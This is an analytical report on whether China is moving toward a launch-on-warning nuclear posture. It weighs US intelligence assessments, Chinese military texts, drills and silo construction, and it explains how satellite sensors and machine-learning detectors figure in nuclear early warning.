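# China, launch-on-warning and AI analysis of satellite data in nuclear early warning

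## Launch-on-warning, China's older posture and two kinds of satellite

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack before it lands. Satellites pick up the heat of rising rockets, large radars track the missiles in flight, and a command centre passes the result to whoever can order retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union both built such systems during the Cold War and arranged to fire some of their own missiles on the basis of their warnings. For decades, China instead kept a small nuclear force, stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and planned to retaliate after a nuclear attack had landed.

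China now has infrared satellites, long-range radars and hundreds of new missile silos. The US Department of Defense says Beijing is pursuing what the Chinese military calls "early warning counterstrike" (预警反击), which the department equates with launch-on-warning. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Emma Cheng (2025) agrees that China is probably moving toward launch-on-warning, but notes that outsiders do not know how much verification China will require before launching. Other analysts think China has assembled the components but has not yet changed its practice.

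A second argument is about machine learning, meaning software that learns from examples to recognise a missile launch or a launcher. It might give Chinese leaders earlier and clearer warning. It might also produce convincing false alarms, or help an opponent find Chinese missiles and so push them to fire sooner. People use a few of the key terms in both arguments loosely.

### When the order goes out

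The US Defense Intelligence Agency's definition of launch-on-warning, which Cheng quotes, turns on two moments. The counterstrike leaves after sensors report incoming missiles and before the first enemy warhead explodes. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, published a minute-by-minute timeline of how the American version would run. With some of its timings set inside a thirty-minute missile flight, the sequence looks roughly like this:

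| Minutes after the attacker fires | Event | A launch at this point is |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Intelligence suggests that an attack is coming | Pre-emption |
| About 1 | Satellites detect the rocket exhaust | Launch-on-warning |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | Launch-on-warning, with confirmation |
| 18 to 20 | The president's order reaches the missile crews | Launch-on-warning, with confirmation |
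| About 30 | The first warheads explode | Launch under attack, in one usage |
| Hours or days later | Surviving forces receive their orders | Ride-out retaliation |

The window for launch-on-warning closes somewhat before the thirtieth minute, because the defender's missiles need time to get clear. The RAND research organisation estimated in 1975 that US Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, according to a declassified paper posted by the National Security Archive (2019).

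Pre-emption differs from all the rest because it happens before anyone has fired. Until 2011, the Department of Defense's dictionary defined a pre-emptive attack as one begun on "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent".

"Launch under attack" has had several meanings. During the Cold War, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it the same way as launch-on-warning. According to the former missile officer Bruce Blair, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used it more narrowly to mean that commanders would wait for confirmation of the attack, though not for widespread destruction. In *Launch on Warning*, Burr (2001) uses it for a third policy, which White House planners favoured in 1960, of firing only after instruments had confirmed nuclear explosions on the ground. In writing about China, "launch under attack" and "launch-on-warning" usually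 both mean a launch before the incoming warheads explode.

Ride-out retaliation is simpler. The country absorbs the strike, finds out what it has left, and fires that.

To launch on warning, a state needs sensors, alerted missiles, and a command system that can take in the warning, reach a decision and send the order within minutes, according to Logan and Saunders (2025) in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*. A state can have these means without relying on them. Adam Lowther and Derek Williams stress this point in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, where they distinguish an option (something leaders could do) from a posture or a doctrine.

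### Why vulnerable missiles invite early launch

A silo cannot move, and an enemy can learn its coordinates years in advance, so it is a natural target for a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. If a country expects to lose most of its silo-based missiles in such a strike, firing them before the enemy's warheads arrive looks like the way to avoid losing them unused.

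The deterrence argument for launch-on-warning is that an attacker knows its targets may be launched before its warheads arrive. Harold Brown, later US defense secretary, wrote in 1970 that this possibility could make a Soviet attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Lowther and Williams add that if an attacker expects the missiles to stay in their silos, it can fire a first wave, check by satellite which silos survived, and fire again at those. If the missiles might be launched at any moment, it has to commit far more warheads at the outset and may still hit empty silos. The Reagan administration wanted this deterrent effect without a commitment to launch on warning, so its policy was to leave Soviet planners unsure while not relying on launch-on-warning "in an irrevocable manner".

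In a model from *Is the Hunt Back On?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, no more than two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles survive a US first strike, even if all the new silo fields are full of armed missiles. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by the US Congress, had called the Chinese and Russian forces "quite survivable" and concluded that Washington could not count on destroying either. They wrote before researchers discovered the silo fields, and they acknowledged that specialists dispute the point. Any such count also depends heavily on how many mobile launchers (trucks that carry, raise and fire a missile) the modeller assumes the attacker can find. A government is drawn towards early launch by its own fear of being disarmed, whether or not that fear is accurate.

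Launch-on-warning risks starting a nuclear war by mistake. In 1960, White House planners recognized that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled, and they doubted that any president should launch them on a sensor report alone. In 1979, William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, argued that American sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that the missile fields were under attack. He added that a retaliatory strike would hit "empty Soviet silos", because the missiles worth targeting would already have been launched. The veteran official Paul Nitze thought launch-on-warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis.

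Tong Zhao's *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (2015) raised the same worry for China and added others. Leaders would have about fifteen minutes at most. They might not know whether the incoming missiles carried nuclear or conventional warheads, or whether the missiles were aimed at China's nuclear forces. Keeping warheads on missiles all the time would itself raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

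A country can protect its missiles without launching on warning. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Kennedy, reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that some would survive any attack. Zhao proposed cheaper options for China. On detecting an attack, it could scatter its mobile launchers or, if there was time, move some missiles into deep tunnels. Early warning can therefore help missiles survive without being fired, and missile defence needs it too, so acquiring warning satellites does not by itself show that a country plans to launch on warning.

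### China before 2013

China tested its first nuclear device in 1964 and pledged that year never to use nuclear weapons first. This no-first-use pledge still applies "at any time and under any circumstances," according to the government's 2025 white paper on arms control. It is disputed whether a launch on warning, before any explosion, would break the pledge. Mao Zedong wanted the bomb chiefly to protect China against nuclear blackmail, and he and his successors believed a "lean and effective" arsenal was enough for that.

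Until researchers identified the new silo fields in 2021, outside analysts estimated that China had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles (Wieninger, 2025). As late as 2020, the Pentagon put China's whole stockpile at around 200 warheads. Hooda (2020), in *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, used an independent estimate of about 320, compared with 5,800 for the United States.

Hooda also writes that China kept most of those warheads in a tunnel complex in Taibai County, in central China, under a unit called Base 67. A regiment moved them by road and rail between the tunnels and the missile bases, and each base held only a few for any length of time. In peacetime, the missile units had no warheads fitted. At the second alert level, the brigades would receive warheads, and at the third, units would be ready to fire. Missile submarines were the exception, because a crew cannot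 collect its warheads once it is at sea.

Foreign researchers have pieced these details together from scattered evidence, so estimates of the resulting delay vary. In 2015 Zhao reported a belief that China would wait days, or even a week, after an attack before retaliating. A notice for a 2026 seminar by Zhao at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security puts the delay at "hours, or possibly days".

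Thirty minutes' notice would have done little for China's older nuclear force, because a missile can't launch on warning if its warhead is stored a train journey away. If foreign analysts are right about its targeting, China also had little reason to launch quickly. American planners wanted speed because many of their targets, such as Soviet missiles and bombers, might be gone within the hour. Chinese planners are thought to have intended limited retaliation against civilian targets such as cities, which could be struck later. According to Cheng, the traditional Chinese view was that early warning was unnecessary if forces could survive an attack and strike back.

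Mistakes were also much less dangerous under the older posture. China would have recognized a false alarm when no explosions followed. If it had missed a real attack, it would have lost the chance to hide or scatter some missiles, but its plan for retaliation never depended on detecting the attack in advance. Under launch-on-warning, a false alarm can start a war, and China can lose its missile force if it fails to detect an attack.

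### Two kinds of satellite

The satellite data used in nuclear early warning comes from at least two very different kinds of satellite, though commentators on AI and nuclear warning often speak of it as one thing.

An early-warning satellite carries an infrared sensor that detects the hot exhaust of a missile as it climbs. A US Air Force sensor made the first such detection from space in May 1963. Most of these satellites sit in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and each have roughly a third of the globe in view. Others follow long elliptical orbits that cover the far north. Their observation is continuous, or nearly so. The older American type scanned each spot every ten seconds as it spun.

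Such a satellite can detect a launch within a minute or so and establish where it came from and roughly which direction it is heading. Two satellites viewing the same plume from different angles give a better track. Once the engines burn out, after three to five minutes for a large missile, there is little left to detect and radar has to take over. The infrared signal does not show whether the warhead is nuclear. Big rockets are also easier to detect than weapons that produce less heat. Richter and Tom (2026) point out in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that cruise missiles and bombers give off far less heat, so an attack with those might produce no launch warning at all.

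An imaging satellite takes pictures of the ground from a much lower orbit, usually at several hundred kilometres, and circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. A site is in view for only a few minutes per pass, and a single satellite may not have another good view of it for a day or more. A large constellation can reduce the gap to hours or less. Optical cameras need daylight and clear skies. Radar imagers work through cloud and darkness, though their pictures are harder to interpret.

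Imaging satellites can show slower changes, such as whether bombers have moved out of their shelters, a submarine is still at its pier, or a missile unit has left its garrison, but they would catch a missile launch only by luck. Outside researchers found China's three silo fields in satellite images during construction. Those images could not establish which finished silos would hold missiles, and no image shows what orders a crew has received.

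Early-warning satellites therefore provide launch detection, a report that missiles have already been fired. Imaging satellites contribute to pre-launch warning, which may come hours or weeks ahead and is always partly a guess about intentions. Official language blurs the two. When China's 2015 defence white paper promised to "improve strategic early warning", Zhao could not tell whether it meant a missile-detection network or the broader task of watching an enemy mobilise. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) shows a similar ambiguity in a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, which defines strategic warning as notice that may come anywhere from minutes to days or longer before hostilities.

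### What a machine-learning detector does

With infrared data, a detector receives a stream of brightness readings and must distinguish a launch from background sources such as sunlight glinting off clouds, the aurora, fires and other satellites. Engineers train it on labelled past events, such as test launches and harmless flashes, until it can score new events by how closely they resemble a launch. The shape of the signal (how fast it brightens, how long it lasts and how it moves) may also indicate the type of missile.

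With pictures, the detector searches for objects or changes. It might mark every shape in a large image that resembles a missile truck, or compare two images of one base and flag what is new. It normally produces a ranked list for a human analyst, who has time to order another picture, whereas an officer handling a launch report has only minutes.

In both jobs, the system raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, while raising it causes the system to miss more real attacks. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors at once, but at any given level of quality an operator can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Strategic Command's instruction says that operators can adjust this trade-off but can never eliminate erroneous reports. The United States makes the trade-off differently for different users. Commanders near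 a battlefield accept more false reports in return for speed, because their troops have very little time to take cover. For warning of a nuclear attack on North America, the instruction requires an unambiguous report.

### Separate confirmation or one combined answer

The main American safeguard against acting on a false alarm is called dual phenomenology. It requires two physically different kinds of sensor, in practice infrared satellites and radar, to each confirm an attack. Sunlight on a cloud, for example, may fool a heat sensor but will not return a radar echo.

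If each sensor wrongly reports an attack once in a thousand occasions, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million. But requiring both to report an attack also means missing more real ones, about two in a hundred if each sensor misses one in a hundred. Leaders must also wait for the missiles to come within radar range. And the errors are no longer independent when a fault lies in something that both sensors share. One night in 1979 or 1980 (accounts differ), Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call reporting that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Someone had put a training tape into a warning computer. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when word came that other warning systems showed no attack.

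Sensor fusion instead combines the data from several sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. It can detect a faint signal in noise, reaches an answer sooner, and keeps working if one sensor fails. But it may remove the ability to check each sensor separately. Richter and Tom fear that Chinese officers under time pressure would act on a confident fused assessment instead of waiting for two independent ones. They grant that a military can fuse its data and still keep the two-sensor rule if it preserves a separate assessment from each type of sensor.

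### What "shorter warning times" can mean

Writers who say that AI will shorten warning times may have any of three things in mind, and one of them is good news for the leader who has to decide. The arithmetic is easy to set out:

*decision time = flight time − (detection + reporting + order transmission + missile launch)*

In a thirty-minute missile flight, detection might take one minute, analysis and reporting nine, transmitting the order two, and launching the retaliatory missiles and getting them clear five. That leaves the leader thirteen minutes to decide. If faster software cuts analysis and reporting from nine minutes to six, the leader has sixteen. Chambers and colleagues recommend better warning because it gives the leader this extra time, and several Chinese analysts whom Richter and Tom cite expect AI to add decision time in the same way.

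An opponent's AI can instead reduce the warning a defender gets. If the opponent can find a mobile launcher in minutes instead of days, it can strike with less of the visible searching and massing of forces that would have revealed its plans. It might also choose weapons with shorter flights, such as missiles from a submarine close to the coast, or ones that early-warning satellites can barely detect. Faster analysis by the defender can recover only part of the warning lost in these cases.

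The last meaning is that leaders may still have the thirteen minutes but decide in four, because they believe the enemy's machines are outpacing them or because they face a screen showing a high-confidence answer and a countdown. Existing procedures already favour speed. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, said the American system is "not designed to debate the decision". Software that gives leaders more time does not help if they feel unable to use it. A survivable force can help, because a president who expects to have missiles left after an attack has less reason to hurry. According to an internal critique of launch under attack from the Carter years, a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

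## The case that China is adopting launch-on-warning

The US government has been telling Congress since at least 2020 that China wants to be able to launch its nuclear missiles on warning. Cheng, writing at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reached much the same view after studying Chinese military writing and hardware.

Those who think China is adopting launch-on-warning argue that it would explain several things China is doing at once. China has begun to fill its new silos with solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly, and its satellites and radars could report an attack in time to launch them. The Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, practises firing fast. A Chinese military textbook also favourably describes launching before the enemy's warheads explode.

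### How the official wording has changed

In its 2020 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon wrote that China intended to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces. According to *The Pentagon's Annual Report on China's Military Just Dropped* in The National Interest, the Pentagon reasoned that China would be unlikely to add vulnerable silo-based missiles unless it expected to fire them before they were hit, and that better early warning was making this possible. It also cited drills in which a missile battalion stood ready to launch, rotating to standby positions as often as monthly. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, called this evidence "unclear".

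The Pentagon made that argument a year before outside researchers found the three large silo fields, a discovery that made its case look much stronger. Either it had reasoned well from a few silos, or it already knew about the fields, where construction began in March 2020. Air & Space Forces Magazine summarised the department's 2021 report as finding that China was "moving toward" launch-on-warning.

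Three later documents repeat the judgement: the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Nuclear Challenges* (2024), the Department of Defense's annual report (December 2024), and the renamed Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

| Date | Judgement | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | China intends "moving to a launch-on-warning (LOW) posture" | Silo building, standby drills, better early warning |
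| October 2024 (Defense Intelligence Agency) | China "is implementing" the posture | Military writings, exercises since 2017 |
| December 2024 | China "is working to implement" it "this decade" | The same, plus the rate of silo arming and a double missile launch in 2023 |
| December 2025 | China "probably made progress on its attempts to achieve" the capability | New satellites, loaded silos, a salvo of several missiles in 2024 |

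The wording of these assessments has not grown steadily stronger. The Defense Intelligence Agency's is the most confident. The latest edition of the department's report has the most concrete evidence, yet it changes "posture" to "capability". It also describes early warning counterstrike as "similar to" launch-on-warning, whereas the previous edition treated it as the Chinese term for the same thing. The change could be important if it marks the difference between an option and a posture, or it may only reflect who drafted the paragraph. The department still thinks the missiles in the new silos are "very likely intended to support" early warning counterstrike.

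The two 2024 documents should count as one piece of evidence, because the Defense Intelligence Agency is part of the Department of Defense and the documents' passages on launch-on-warning share whole sentences. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the latest of the Federation of American Scientists' regular estimates, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) warn that reports on China in general build on each other's estimates, sometimes without the reader knowing. They add that US statements rarely come with evidence, because publishing it could expose sources, and can lean towards the worst case.

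US estimates of China's warhead numbers, which are easier to judge than its intentions, have erred in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the total in the low 200s. The Pentagon then expected the stockpile to at least double by 2030, and by its own count it had roughly tripled by 2024.

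The Pentagon does not appear to have released a 2026 edition by early December 2026, although the last two both came out in December.

American officials also argue that China is returning to an old ambition. The Department of Defense says that in the 1970s and 1980s China considered using ground radars to support launch-on-warning for its first silo missiles, but the warning system was apparently unreliable. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, Chinese leaders dropped several nuclear projects in the 1980s because the country lacked the technical base and the outside world looked less threatening. By around 2010 China had better factories, and it now also sees the United States as determined to contain it. The agency says the military has since revived several of the shelved ideas, including early warning counterstrike.

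If that is right, China kept a slow posture for decades partly because of engineering limits, and adopting launch-on-warning would be less of a change than it appears from official statements. But looking into an idea is far from adopting it, and the agency's public account does not show how seriously leaders took it at the time.

### What Chinese military writers have endorsed

The clearest Chinese text is the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' main research institute. In the translation that Cheng quotes, China can rapidly launch a nuclear counterattack "before the enemy nuclear payloads have reached their targets and effectively exploded". The launch must be necessary, the circumstances must be right, and China must have "truly" ascertained that the enemy has already fired nuclear missiles. The academy also wrote that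 such a launch would not conflict with China's no-first-use policy.

The passage permits launch-on-warning but does not require it, since the verb is "can". It also sets a standard of proof that sensors alone may not be able to meet, since they cannot show that a warhead is nuclear. Commanders could cite it to justify either waiting or firing, depending on how strictly they read it. Even so, it shows that the idea was respectable inside the Chinese military more than a decade ago, before China had most of the equipment for it.

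The 2015 defence white paper carries more authority because it is a government document, but Zhao found its promise on "strategic early warning" too vague to interpret precisely. Cheng sees it as a sign of official interest in early warning, and notes that the government repeated the point in its 2025 white paper on arms control. Neither white paper commits China to launching in response to a warning.

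A 2020 textbook, also called *Science of Military Strategy*, is harder to interpret. It does not mention early warning counterstrike, but it calls for the missile force to keep "a relatively high alert state at ordinary times" and to be able to launch soon after receiving an order. Cheng infers that China wants the readiness that early warning counterstrike would bring without committing to launch before enemy warheads detonate. That is possible, but the omission is weak evidence for it, because a force that plans to absorb a strike and then retaliate promptly also needs high alert and quick launches. The Pentagon itself reported in 2020 that Chinese textbooks described high alert as compatible with a "post-strike response".

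One change in the same textbook better supports the wider case. Researchers at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute compared it with the 2017 edition and found that it no longer mentioned limits on China's nuclear forces.

Cheng's other doctrinal evidence is a set of articles from the Rocket Force University of Engineering:

- In 2017, Guo Xiaochuan and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a missile early-warning and counterattack system would perform.
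- In 2019, Meng Yanlei and colleagues worked on how to score each piece of equipment's contribution to such a system.
- In 2020, Sun Zhipeng and colleagues drew up an index for judging the quality of the warning information.

In one of the later articles (dated 2019 in Cheng's text but August 2020 in her footnote), the engineers call early warning counterstrike a "new form" of active defence. They argue that it strengthens deterrence, speeds up the response and spares China the "passive" position of striking back only after being hit. They treat the enemy's first strike as the trigger, which suggests that they too think such a counterstrike is compatible with no-first-use.

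These three articles are some evidence of intent, because people don't usually devise scoring systems for a weapon complex that nobody intends to build. But Chen Guiming's name, with small differences of spelling, appears on all three and on a related article from 2016, so they look like one group's research programme. They are good evidence that Rocket Force engineers were working on the problem and much weaker evidence of what the leadership had decided.

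In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, contradicted the military texts by saying that launch-on-warning would violate no-first-use, and he called on all nuclear countries to give it up. The Department of Defense thinks Beijing believes the two are compatible, which is also the position in the military texts. Fu may have been speaking mainly to a foreign audience, but the textbook writers do not make policy. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom Cheng cites, cautions that military texts need not reflect what leaders think. Cheng replies that censors restrict nuclear debate in China, so the leadership probably at least tolerates views that get into print. The texts are therefore evidence that the leadership tolerates launch-on-warning, but they show little about whether it has adopted it.

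### What the missile units have practised

Most of what outsiders know about training comes from US intelligence or the Chinese military press. The most direct claim comes from the Department of Defense and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which both report, in nearly the same words, that since 2017 the Rocket Force has held exercises "involving early warning of a nuclear strike and LOW responses". If this is accurate, Chinese missile crews have rehearsed the sequence from warning to launch in an explicitly nuclear scenario. Neither agency names the units, describes the drills or explains how it knows.

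The 2024 Pentagon report also describes "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty", in which missile brigades assign a battalion to be ready to launch rapidly while other units keep their launchers, missiles and warheads apart. Kristensen and colleagues point out that such duty does not require nuclear warheads on the missiles, although it doesn't rule them out. A battalion without its warheads can practise every other step of a launch on warning, but it cannot carry out a nuclear strike.

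Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2021 Chinese report by Lu and Liu about an exercise that November. During the exercise, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered a surprise "launch on the spot" to get the battalion's own missile away before the enemy's arrived. The report did not specify whether the battalion had a nuclear or a conventional role. Kristensen and colleagues think the exercise suggests that the Rocket Force is practising for launch-on-warning.

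The drill is certainly practice at firing under threat. Its value as evidence about nuclear weapons is limited by the missing detail about the unit, and also by the fact that the battalion commander made the decision. In the alert sequence that Kristensen and colleagues set out, nuclear units fire only on a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party controls the armed forces. Five minutes would leave very little time for that order to arrive. Either the battalion already had authority to fire within the exercise, or the drill resembles a conventional missile unit firing its weapon before it can be destroyed.

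Some launches involved missiles that are clearly part of the nuclear force. In September 2023 the Rocket Force fired two intercontinental missiles in quick succession from training silos into western China, and it fired several more in December 2024. The Pentagon sees both events as signs that China can launch silo missiles rapidly, as early warning counterstrike would require. But a crew could also fire this quickly after an attack if its silos survived.

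In September 2024 China also fired an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, suggested the launch might have simulated an early warning counterstrike. But the Department of War says China was probably rehearsing the kind of launch it might use in wartime to frighten an opponent, and checking that the missile worked at full range. Cheng counts the test as evidence only if Eveleth is right.

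Chinese troops also still train to retaliate after absorbing a strike. Kristensen and colleagues describe "nuclear attack survival exercises", and Cheng cites Zhao's account of launch drills that assume the enemy has already used nuclear weapons and crews are working amid radioactive contamination. This training is compatible with launch-on-warning, since a country able to launch on warning would still need to fight on if the warning came too late.

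### How the pieces combine

Cheng lists four indicators one would expect to see if China were adopting early warning counterstrike and finds evidence for all four.

| Cheng's indicator | Her evidence | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning satellites | Chinese satellites thought to carry infrared sensors | Warning also helps with missile defence and with scattering mobile launchers |
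| Early-warning radars | Several large phased-array radars | The same |
| Silos on higher alert | The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2024 judgement | It repeats the official US view |
| More research in favour of early warning | The Rocket Force University articles | The same co-author appears throughout |

Her method can yield a negative finding. In the same paper, she lists five signs that China might be abandoning no-first-use, finds evidence for only two, and concludes that China probably is not doing so. But three of her four early-warning indicators would look the same in a country that only wanted the option to launch on warning. Only the fourth, the alert status of the silos, bears directly on how China would use the equipment. She relies on American intelligence for that indicator, so someone who already doubts the official judgement won't find much independent support for it there.

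The evidence that China is adopting launch-on-warning is stronger taken together than piece by piece. Satellites could serve missile defence, quick launches could serve ordinary retaliation, and a textbook passage could be one institute's opinion. But a single decision to adopt launch-on-warning would explain all three without relying on coincidence. A general push for readiness would also explain much of this evidence, and Cheng uses it to explain why more warheads on missiles and higher alert levels need not mean the end of no-first-use.

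The silos are the strongest evidence for launch-on-warning because they are the hardest to explain as part of a general push for readiness. A government that only wanted missiles left after an attack could have put more of them on trucks. China kept liquid-fuelled missiles in silos for decades without a reliable warning system, so silos alone do not imply launch-on-warning. But there were fewer than 25 of those silos, judging by the Pentagon's estimate that China is more than doubling them to about 50. The three new fields have 320, built for missiles that need no fuelling before launch. Even if China never planned to fire early, the new silos would force an attacker to use up warheads. But once China also has sensors that can report an attack in time, it would need a reason to leave the missiles in place to be destroyed.

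Kristensen and colleagues note that the United States and Russia both pair solid-fuel silo missiles with early warning. They think it reasonable to assume that China would want to do the same, though they doubt that it has formally changed its posture.

Oliwier Gorgoń, writing for the Polish outlet Defence24 in September 2026, puts more weight on the sensors and the command chain than on the rising number of warheads. He is right to give the warheads less weight, since a country can enlarge its arsenal and still plan to absorb a first strike. Evidence about the command chain would be the strongest. China has reportedly rehearsed it in exercises since 2017, but the US government has published less about it than about any other part of the case.

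## The case that China has built an option and not yet a posture

David Logan of Tufts University and Phillip Saunders of the US National Defense University studied China's warning and launch systems for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction. In their summary, they credit China with all three parts of a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning (LOW) system: sensors, missiles on alert and a fast command system. But they write that the Chinese military "does not appear to have shifted its nuclear posture to LOW yet".

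"Does not appear" limits the judgement to what outsiders can see, and "yet" allows for a later shift. The judgement and the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2024 statement that China "is implementing" the posture could both be true if China is partway through adopting it. The judgement is also getting old, since INSS, Saunders's research institute, dates the study to July 2025, five months before the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos. Saunders presumably stands by it, because he was still presenting the study to NATO officials in March 2026, as he records in *INSS briefs NATO Committee on Proliferation* (2026).

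### The decisions that turn an option into a posture

China would adopt launch-on-warning as its posture by deciding how and when to use its sensors, missiles and command system, and a picture of a silo doesn't show those decisions. Logan and Saunders include these "key design decisions" in their analysis. Cheng, who thinks China is probably adopting the posture, leaves several of them open: how many silos would take part, how certain leaders would have to be, how much authority they would delegate, and whether they would keep the freedom to wait for explosions. Beijing would also have to choose between running the system every day and switching it on only in a crisis.

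| Decision | A cautious choice | A choice that favours speed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the force | Some of the silos | All three new silo fields |
| When it applies | Only after leaders raise the alert | Every day |
| Proof of attack | Infrared and radar each confirm it | One combined assessment is enough |
| Authority to launch | The top leadership alone | Commanders who hold authority in advance |
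| Effect of a confirmed warning | Leaders may still wait for impact | Everyone expects an order to fire |

Whether a country is ready to launch on warning every day or only in a crisis probably matters most for the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. A country that is always ready will have its missiles ready when that alarm comes. If it is ready only during one two-week crisis per decade, the chance that the alarm falls inside those two weeks is about one in 260. The real advantage of crisis-only readiness would be smaller, because a crisis brings more military activity that could trigger false alarms and makes leaders more likely to believe them.

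Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension, perhaps even a conventional war, which would leave time to fit warheads to missiles. Crisis-only readiness might therefore satisfy Beijing. They also describe a six-step alert sequence that other researchers have reconstructed from Chinese sources. It runs from everyday duty through three classes of preparation to a preparatory order with exact timings, and then a formal order to fire. Crisis-only launch-on-warning would fit this sequence because missile units could complete most of the steps in advance. The sequence would be too slow for an everyday posture, since nobody could get through six steps in the thirty minutes of a missile's flight.

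According to Cheng, the United States keeps its missiles on alert partly because putting them back on alert in a crisis could be destabilising. China would face a worse version of this problem. If it had to send warheads to hundreds of silos by road and rail, American satellites might detect the convoys, and American officials might mistake them for preparations to attack.

The Communist Party's preference for tight control also suggests that China has not yet adopted a launch-on-warning posture. Saunders (2021) told a US congressional commission that the Party prefers "negative control", which ensures that nobody can use a nuclear weapon without explicit authorisation, over "positive control", which ensures that the weapons always work when leaders order their use. Xi Jinping has since purged the Rocket Force's leadership, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would hand warheads to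 the military under normal circumstances.

This is a good argument against delegation but a weaker one against launch-on-warning, because a leader can keep sole authority to launch and still plan to use it within minutes. The Party may also have loosened its control. Some US officials told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese missile submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, although nobody has confirmed it. If the submarines do, Beijing already trusts some crews with armed missiles where it can barely supervise them.

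### Other explanations for the build-up

Kristensen and colleagues argue that silos, sensors and launch drills are "not necessarily evidence" of a formal shift in China's nuclear posture, citing 2023 work by Taylor Fravel, Henrik Hiim and Magnus Trøan. They write that China could "just as likely" want to be able to scatter its forces in a crisis and launch quickly if it had to, without launching first or on warning. They add that the warning network might one day serve a missile defence system.

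The need to scatter mobile missiles is a good explanation for the sensors. A missile truck that gets twenty minutes' notice and averages 40 kilometres an hour will be about 13 kilometres from its garrison when the warheads land, which is probably far enough to survive a warhead aimed at the garrison. Scattering doesn't explain why China would want warning for its silo-based missiles, though, because they can't move.

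A wish to launch quickly after an attack explains the solid-fuel missiles and the salvo tests. Sensors would also help by recording where the attack came from, which a country within range of American, Russian and Indian missiles needs to know before it retaliates, however long it waits. This explanation is weaker if too few silo missiles would survive to be worth launching. Kristensen and colleagues think China can retaliate whatever happens, because it can hide launchers in tunnels across large mountain ranges and no attacker could destroy them all. In the CSIS model, however, only two or three intercontinental missiles survive. A Chinese planner who trusted the tunnels could wait, but one who believed the CSIS result would see little reason to hold the silo missiles back. Outsiders do not know which estimate Chinese leaders are using.

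Missile defence explains one part of the evidence well. Richter and Tom found that Chinese military researchers studying how to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft connect this work with interception and air defence, not with a nuclear counterstrike. Missile defence is a less convincing explanation for infrared satellites and long-range radars. Chinese officials' own documents list strategic early warning among the capabilities that support nuclear deterrence and counterstrike, though the officials may also have missile defence in mind.

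Those three explanations don't account for the silos, which are the best evidence that China is adopting launch-on-warning. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that China built them for a combination of reasons. More missiles have a better chance of getting past American defences, a mixture of silos and trucks is harder to disable by any single method, and China may also want the prestige of a large force. They also note that the three new fields are deeper inland than nearly all of China's other intercontinental missile bases, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. If so, an enemy would probably need nuclear weapons to destroy the silos. Attacking 320 silos with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, slightly more than China's estimated stockpile of 620.

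The inland location is a particularly useful clue because it addresses a worry that launch-on-warning handles badly, a conventional strike on China's nuclear missiles. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, a second 2023 work by Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, examined how conventional and nuclear forces have become mixed up in the rivalry between China and the United States. A conventional strike could leave Beijing to choose between losing its nuclear missiles and breaking its no-first-use pledge. Putting the missiles out of range makes that choice less likely. Silos may also suit a suspicious leadership better than trucks do, since a missile that stays in place is easier to guard and supervise.

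None of these motives rules out launch-on-warning, and a government could hold all of them at once, but they weaken the inference that only a plan to fire early could justify so many silos. Kristensen and colleagues also note that China has for decades kept missiles that it would arm in a crisis and try to launch before an enemy destroyed them. They offer this as a sign of continuity. But if China always hoped to fire before losing its missiles, poor warning may have been the main thing that kept it from doing so, and its warning is now much better.

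### Why an option might be enough

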